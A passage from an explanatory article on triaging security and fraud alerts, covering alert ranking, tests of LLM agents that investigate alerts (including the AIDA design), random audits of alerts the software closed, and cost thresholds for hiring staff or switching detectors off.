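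Much of the advantage depends on waiting about half an hour, because the best version looked at alerts both before and after the one it was scoring. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the average AUC fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. They call this trade-off manageable, but a team that needs to stop an attack within minutes would see a much smaller gain than the headline figure.

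The datasets were also easier than many real queues. Seven came from test networks with simulated users, and the eighth combined a real company's activity with a simulated attack. In six of the eight, at least 12% of alerts were real, compared with about 0.01% at the Illinois computing centre. The researchers left out one set of 130,000 alerts because only two were real, which would have made the results unstable. This was statistically sound, but it removed the data most like a busy security centre's.

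Risk-based alerting would probably have ranked the Illinois database break-in, with its 1,101 alerts, at the top of the list, but it might have ranked the cryptocurrency mining low, because that set off only one relevant alert on a day with nearly 25,000. An attacker who knows about the scoring can spread out the steps of an attack, though one step often triggers several rules at once. Uetz and colleagues did not test whether analysts found more attacks or felt less tired with the new ranking.

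### AI as the first investigator

Language models can search logs and write up their conclusions, so they can take over much of the first check. How well they do this depends heavily on how developers organise the search. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network. Of the 225 alerts caused by attacks, the best design wrongly closed 40.4% and the worst 70.2%.

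The researchers read the agents' records to find out why. The agents often treated an empty search as evidence of innocence, although it may only mean that they searched for the wrong thing. One design, which chose each search after reading the last result, closed 30% of attack alerts when it found some records and 99% when it found none. Asking an agent to review its own answer introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and reversed 79 correct ones, and in another it corrected 25 and reversed 132. The agents also searched no harder before closing an alert than before passing it to a person, although a closed alert may never get another look.

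The researchers then built AIDA to avoid these failures. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 230 alerts to analysts, 12 of which were false. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents. In a smaller test, removing the second agent made no clear difference and more than halved the text the models processed, so a simpler design may do nearly as well.

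These numbers look better than they are because the test set was easy to sort. Two detection rules, both about errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did on both measures. AIDA also missed four of those five alerts. Uetz and colleagues used alerts from the same simulated attack, and severity alone ranked the alerts from one of the two detection systems almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99.

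The five designs that missed 40% or more failed even though the test was easy. AIDA also did well on a second simulated attack, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two false ones. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

Field evidence is still scarce, and some of it comes from vendors. Ndichu and colleagues count a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for analysts, as evidence from production, but place it in a lower group for vendors' studies and preprints. Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent measured how analysts worked with the agent's verdicts, but not how many attacks an agent would miss if it closed alerts by itself for months.

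If the payment company's alerts were as easy to sort as those in the main AIDA test, the software would pass on 92 of the 95 true alerts and about 59 of the 5,000 false ones, at a cost of about $555 a day. Five investigators could check all 151 and, at 80% sensitivity, would find about 74 frauds a day, compared with the 64 that 120 investigators find when they check alerts at random. The best of the other five designs would miss more true alerts, so investigators would find only 45 frauds a day. Both designs would clear the queue, so managers could not see this difference by watching the backlog.

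An automated check can also repeat the detector's mistakes if it uses the same data. Network logs would not reveal that a customer has bought another company or that a colleague is testing a scanner. Three of AIDA's seven misses were alerts whose log entries were identical to harmless ones except for times and process numbers. Giving the software access to staff calendars, maintenance records and lists of approved tools would help more with such cases than adding another agent to review the same logs.

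### Auditing closed alerts

Managers can find out what automatic closing costs by having people recheck a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose they want to know if 1% or more of closed alerts were real. If the true share is 1%, the chance that a sample of n alerts contains no real case is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. They need this to be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

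If 1% of closed alerts are mistakes, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the share of mistakes you want to detect. At ten minutes per alert, the audit takes about 50 hours, or a little over eight days of one investigator's time.

A clean audit of 299 closed alerts may not be very reassuring. With AIDA's accuracy, the payment company's software would close about 4,944 alerts a day. If 1% of those were real, it would be closing 49 frauds a day, more than half of all the true alerts. To detect a share of 0.1%, or about five frauds a day, the company would need to check nearly 3,000 closed alerts, which would take one person 83 days of work. It could spread the checks over several weeks if the software did not change during that time.

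These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every real case. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who judged emails without AI missed 17% of the attacks, and those who saw a false "safe" verdict missed 46%. At those miss rates, the auditor would need 360 or 554 checks instead of 299. Auditors should therefore not see the software's verdict. Managers can also plant known cases in the queue, as Evans and colleagues did with breast X-rays, to measure how many the software and the auditors catch.

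An audit finds mistakes faster if part of the sample comes from places where mistakes are likely. Across the five designs that performed poorly, agents closed 1,148 alerts after searches that returned nothing, and 211 of them (18%) came from attacks. A random sample of 15 such closures would have had a 95% chance of including an attack. The company should still draw some of its sample from all closed alerts, because nobody knows every weakness of the software in advance. A team can also silently record the alerts that exclusion rules suppress and sample them in the same way.

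### More staff or a higher threshold

Researchers have modelled the choice between hiring investigators and sending them fewer alerts, but there is little direct evidence from organisations that tried both. HSBC increased its reviewers of wire alerts from four to about 430, but its settlement papers do not show how many more launderers each additional reviewer found. Topper and Ferrazares estimated how many more officers Chicago would need to offset its delays, but the city did not hire those officers, so nobody could test the estimate.

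A common starting point is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that an alert is real, closing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed case, and checking it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alert. Checking is cheaper when

p ≥ cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a missed case)

Chowdhury and Tanvir apply this formula, assuming that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alert, and get a threshold of 9.1%. The formula treats the cost of a false alert as fixed, but when the queue is full, each false alert can keep a real one from being checked. A team at 118% utilisation should therefore use a higher threshold than a team with time to spare, even if both care equally about missed cases.

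For the payment company, raising the threshold is the better first step. It increases the number of frauds found from 64 to 72 a day with the same 120 investigators. Hiring 22 more investigators and keeping the original threshold would increase it to 76. If an investigator costs $300 a day, finding those four extra frauds would cost $6,600 a day, or $1,650 each. Hiring makes sense only if the average fraud costs the company more than that.

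Hiring more staff is a better use of money when the extra alerts are fairly precise or missing a case would have serious consequences. It may also be the only option when the law fixes what an organisation has to check. But hiring is slow, and trainees initially take up experienced colleagues' time. A bank with a backlog could raise its alert threshold or improve its ranking now, then lower the threshold as new investigators finish training. It should also check a sample of the alerts below the higher threshold to estimate how many real cases it is missing.

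### When to switch a system off

Some systems cost more to check than they are worth at any threshold. An alert is worth checking if

precision × share of true alerts nobody else would report × investigator's sensitivity × value of catching a case > cost of the check

In Durham, people called 911 about 50 of the 52 serious gun incidents, so for those 50 the sensors could add little except speed. An evaluation of alerts should also count what investigators would otherwise have done with the time they spent checking them.

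Low precision alone does not justify switching a system off. Only 1.9% of the payment company's alerts are correct, but at $300 a day for 36 checks, each fraud found costs about $560, which could be well worth paying. Burglar alarms were worse value for the Salt Lake City police. At the department's estimate of $60 a response, the 9,439 responses in 2000 cost about $566,000, or $8,800 for each valid alarm. At the same cost per response and the arrest rate in the California study, each arrest would cost $120,000.

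The city stopped police from answering most of these alarms but did not ask anyone to remove them. The alarms may still scare burglars away or bring a guard, so the city could end the costly police response without losing all of the benefit. A security team can similarly keep a noisy rule's alerts out of the queue but record them for later investigations.

Before giving up a system, an organisation can stop sending its alerts to staff in randomly chosen weeks or districts and compare the results. Chicago removed its gunshot sensors everywhere at once, which made it hard to separate the effect of the removal from that of the change of season. During the trial, the software should keep recording alerts, so that staff can later count the real cases that only it detected. This works for burglaries and shootings, which people usually discover in other ways. Money laundering is rarely discovered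 otherwise, so a bank would have to investigate a sample of the unsent alerts to learn what it had missed. Banks also have a legal duty to watch for suspicious activity, so they would need to replace a bad detector with a better one instead of turning it off.
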